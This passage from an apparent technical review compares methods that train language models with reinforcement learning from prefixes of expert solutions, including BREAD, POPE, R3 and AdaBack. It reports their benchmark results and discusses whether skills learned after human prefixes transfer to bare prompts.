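*BREAD* (Xuechen Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses expert text only when the model fails without it. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts from the bare prompt. If any succeed, training uses those eight attempts. If all fail, the algorithm searches for an opening of an expert solution from which some attempts succeed and others fail, and trains on those. It needs this mix because BREAD builds on GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each attempt against its group's average. When every attempt fails, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing.

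The BREAD paper tested its method on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, mostly against other ways of training on the same expert solutions. On NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of maths problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.7 per cent with BREAD and 53.7 per cent when it first learned to imitate the expert solutions and then went through ordinary RL. On the easier MATH benchmark, the two methods scored about the same, at 84.3 and 84.6 per cent.

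Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026, *POPE*) used much harder problems, 256 that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had failed in all 128 attempts at each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model succeeded at least once. In training, half the rollouts had both the problem and this opening, and half had only the problem.

After training, Qwen3-4B solved 42.5 per cent of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts without help, compared with 32.9 per cent after ordinary RL. It had trained on these problems, so the competition benchmarks AIME and HMMT are a better test of what it had learned. The table compares the three methods with ordinary RL, all tested without a prefix.

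| Study | Model | Test | Ordinary RL | RL with expert prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K (school maths) | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Xi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Average of eight tasks | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | MATH | 68.1% | 84.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7% | 36.1% |
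| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AIME 2025 | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | HMMT 2025 | 31.0% | 37.8% |

The gain on AIME 2025 is about one problem, since that contest has 30.

Qu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens in training, about 300 times the length of Chang and colleagues' summaries. The *H* · C · ε guarantee is also about 300 times weaker at that length if C and ε stay the same. The gains at this length show that the benefit isn't confined to short answers, but not how it changes with length, because the models and tasks also differ.

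### When the expert writes unlike the model

The smallest of these gains, 1.4 points, is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath-CoT. The expert solutions there were a poor match for so small a model. When it learned to imitate all of them before RL, it scored 24.2 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent from RL alone. The small gain from expert prefixes fits Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' warning about experts that the learner cannot copy. But the model may instead have been near its limit, since DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on about 800,000 examples, reached only 36.8 per cent.

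Zhang and colleagues support BREAD with a proof about a walker that must get from position 0 to position K on a number line. The walker can move only one position at a time, whereas the expert jumps several at once. Imitation teaches the walker nothing, because it cannot make the expert's jumps, and a random walk seldom reaches K in the time allowed. If the walker instead starts at the last position the expert visited before K, it soon finds its way to K. It can then start one expert position earlier, connect to the path it already knows, and repeat this until it starts from 0.

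The proof requires the walker to reach exactly the positions the expert visited. In text, only one route leads to each prefix, so a model that reaches the expert's lemma in its own words has a different prefix. The proof does not guarantee that the skill the model learned after the expert's prefix will work after its own.

Qu and colleagues suggest a reason why training from human prefixes might carry over. They propose that the useful notion of state in a long piece of reasoning is the model's internal representation of its progress, and that different texts can lead to nearly the same representation. A reasoning model revisits and checks its earlier steps, so it may come close to the state produced by the expert's text on its own.

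The same study compared two ways of training on the human experts' solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on whole solutions lowered the model's AIME score from 48.1 per cent to 33.9 per cent, while RL that started from the openings of those solutions raised it from 48.1 to 53.1 per cent.

### Skills that stay behind with the prefix

Qu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to disprove it. POPE puts the human text in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution, whereas DR-PO puts the text at the start of the model's answer. With POPE, the model therefore writes its answer from the first token and can repeat the human steps. In a second version, the instruction told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the human text.

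With the second instruction, the model solved more of the hard problems when it had the human opening, but fewer without it. This is the clearest case of a skill that does not transfer, and it occurred even though half of the rollouts started from the problem alone. Even a substantial share of bare-prompt practice therefore does not by itself ensure that skills learned after human prefixes carry over.

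Qu and colleagues conclude that the ban reduced the overlap between the states the model visits with the human text and those it visits without it. A simpler explanation leads to the same prediction. A model that restates the human steps in its own words practises writing them, which it must do when it has no human text to start from. A model that goes straight to the next step doesn't get this practice, and neither does one trained with DR-PO's strict resets. The missing practice may matter little for a summary but a great deal for a proof.

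BREAD gives some evidence that training from expert prefixes does carry over. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems that always came with the first 40 per cent of the expert solution. Its accuracy rose on problems with long hints, as they expected, but also on problems without hints, which surprised them. The 200 test questions came from the same collection as the training problems, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with its problems.

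Expert prefixes also help little when a model already succeeds often. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, found that neither ordinary RL nor their own prefix-based method helped models that had already learned to follow instructions or had seen most of the problem types in pretraining. They think such models have little left to explore. This fits Kakade and Langford's original purpose for resets, which was to help a learner that almost never succeeds by trial and error. But BREAD achieved large gains on MATH with instruction-trained models, so a model's training history alone does not determine whether prefixes help.

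### Taking the prefix away

Before settling on the mixed starts of R3, Xi and colleagues tried to prepare the model for the bare prompt by starting it near the answer and moving the start back in stages. The model first trained on only the last part of each solution, then on longer parts, and finally on the whole. Its accuracy dropped sharply at each change of stage. Its final accuracy averaged 62.8 per cent over the eight tasks, compared with 61.5 for ordinary RL and 65.6 for the mixture, and on one task it did worse than ordinary RL. Xi and colleagues think the model overfitted to the simple patterns of the early stages. The two-token example shows how that could happen, since a model that gives nearly all its probability to one continuation is slow to learn another.

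Another experiment gave larger rewards for success from starts farther from the answer, to push the model towards long rollouts. On GSM8K this lowered accuracy from 50.5 per cent to between 41.9 and 45.1 per cent.

AdaBack, a method from Amani and colleagues, adjusts how much of the solution it reveals separately for each problem. It draws the share to reveal from a range that starts at 0 to 100 per cent. If it reveals 60 per cent and the model mostly fails, the next draw comes from between 60 and 100 per cent. If the model then does well with 80 per cent revealed, the next draw comes from between 0 and 80 per cent. Occasionally the method reveals nothing, so that the model also trains under the conditions in which it will be used.

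They compared the methods on an artificial task similar to the running tally that illustrated how errors spread. The model sees 16 binary digits and writes 16 pairs. In each pair the first digit is free, and the second must record whether the running total of ones among the input digits and free digits is odd or even. A model that guesses gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts on average. They gave Llama 3.2 1B 1,024 solved examples, which is too few for supervised training to teach the rule.

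| Method | Reward from the bare prompt | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, then ordinary RL | 0.1 (for correct format only) | Until it levelled off |
| R3, with starts spread evenly over the solution | 0.8 | More than 16,000 |
| AdaBack | Close to 1 | Under 700 |

Transfer should be easy here. A comparator that picks its free digits at random and gets every tally right writes prefixes with the same distribution as the process that produced the examples, so its coverage coefficient is 1. The result is good evidence that resets can solve an exploration problem, but weak evidence about transfer from human text that differs from the model's own.

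Amani and colleagues also report that AdaBack beat ordinary RL, with or without supervised training first, on three maths datasets with Llama 3 base models. It did well when they joined school problems to make the reasoning longer, and when they rewrote the numbers in base 7, which would have been rare in the models' training data.

Other schedules are fixed in advance. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) shortens a teacher's prefix along a cosine curve. POPE has no such schedule, and Qu and colleagues consider one unnecessary for reasoning models because these models revisit their earlier steps anyway. Their experiment doesn't test that claim directly, since it has no version in which the prefix shrinks.

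BREAD needs no preset schedule, because as the model improves, more of its own first attempts succeed and fewer problems need expert text. Over the training run, BREAD used expert text for 36.7 per cent of the NuminaMath-CoT samples and 19.1 per cent of the MATH samples. Swamy and colleagues' robots gained nothing from a complex schedule, but the staged version of R3 suggests that training suffers when a schedule removes one kind of start entirely before the model has mastered the next. R3's mixture and AdaBack's ranges both avoid this.

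### Restarting from the model's own text

The main comparisons for DR-PO, R3, BREAD and POPE compare training from expert prefixes with RL from the prompt alone or with supervised training. A closer control would restart the model partway through its own answers.

Several methods restart this way, but for other reasons. *Re²* (2026) samples complete answers, cuts each one at a random point in its first 80 per cent, and has the model write several continuations from every cut, to teach it to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and start again. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model divide its reasoning into separate thoughts, then returns to a thought where the model finds a mistake and tries again from there. According to the paper, such a reset "introduces no distributional shift", because the model could have written the prefix anyway. That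 is true of each prefix by itself, but if training returns most often to the places where the model finds its mistakes, those prefixes occur more often in training than in use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' examples show that how often each prefix occurs can matter as much as which prefixes occur.

A model's own prefixes take no expert to write, and they will certainly occur when the model is used. But they contain only ideas the model can already produce. On the problems Qu and colleagues chose, where all 128 attempts had failed, hardly any of the many prefixes taken from the model's own answers would be good.

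*Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* (2025) returns both to promising points in the model's earlier attempts and to points in a correct solution. A value model picks the promising points, and the paper concedes that some contain errors from which the model can't reach the answer. Chen and colleagues found that PPO's value estimates were hardly better than an average for each problem, which is a reason to expect the value model to pick many such points.

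*EvoCoT* (2025) shows the model the final answer and has it write a solution that leads there, then trains the model to continue from that solution with more and more of the ending removed. The prefixes are in the model's own style but draw on knowledge it lacked. This is roughly what the theory recommends: good prefixes that the model could plausibly have written. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its prefixes from long reasoning traces written by language models, so it also uses no human solutions. It argues that training from prefixes with no useful information does no worse than ordinary RL. This is plausible for a prefix that makes no difference to what should come next, but the two-token example shows that informative prefixes can leave a model worse off.

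Xu and colleagues, who train models to recover from faulty reasoning, come closest to a direct comparison. They took faulty prefixes from a weaker model, the model in training, and random text. Prefixes from the weaker model gave the best overall performance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to interference that persisted late in training. So outside prefixes beat the model's own in at least one setting. But the model had to overcome these faulty prefixes, whereas it should build on the good human prefixes used in the other studies.

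A fair test of good prefixes would match human and self-written ones on how hard the problem is to finish from them. An expert's opening usually leaves the model closer to the answer than its own opening does, so an unmatched comparison would mix the effect of who wrote the text with the effect of how much of the problem it solves. Researchers could use repeated rollouts, as Chen and colleagues did, to pair human and self-written prefixes that give the model the same chance of success, then train one copy of the model on each set and test both from the prompt alone.
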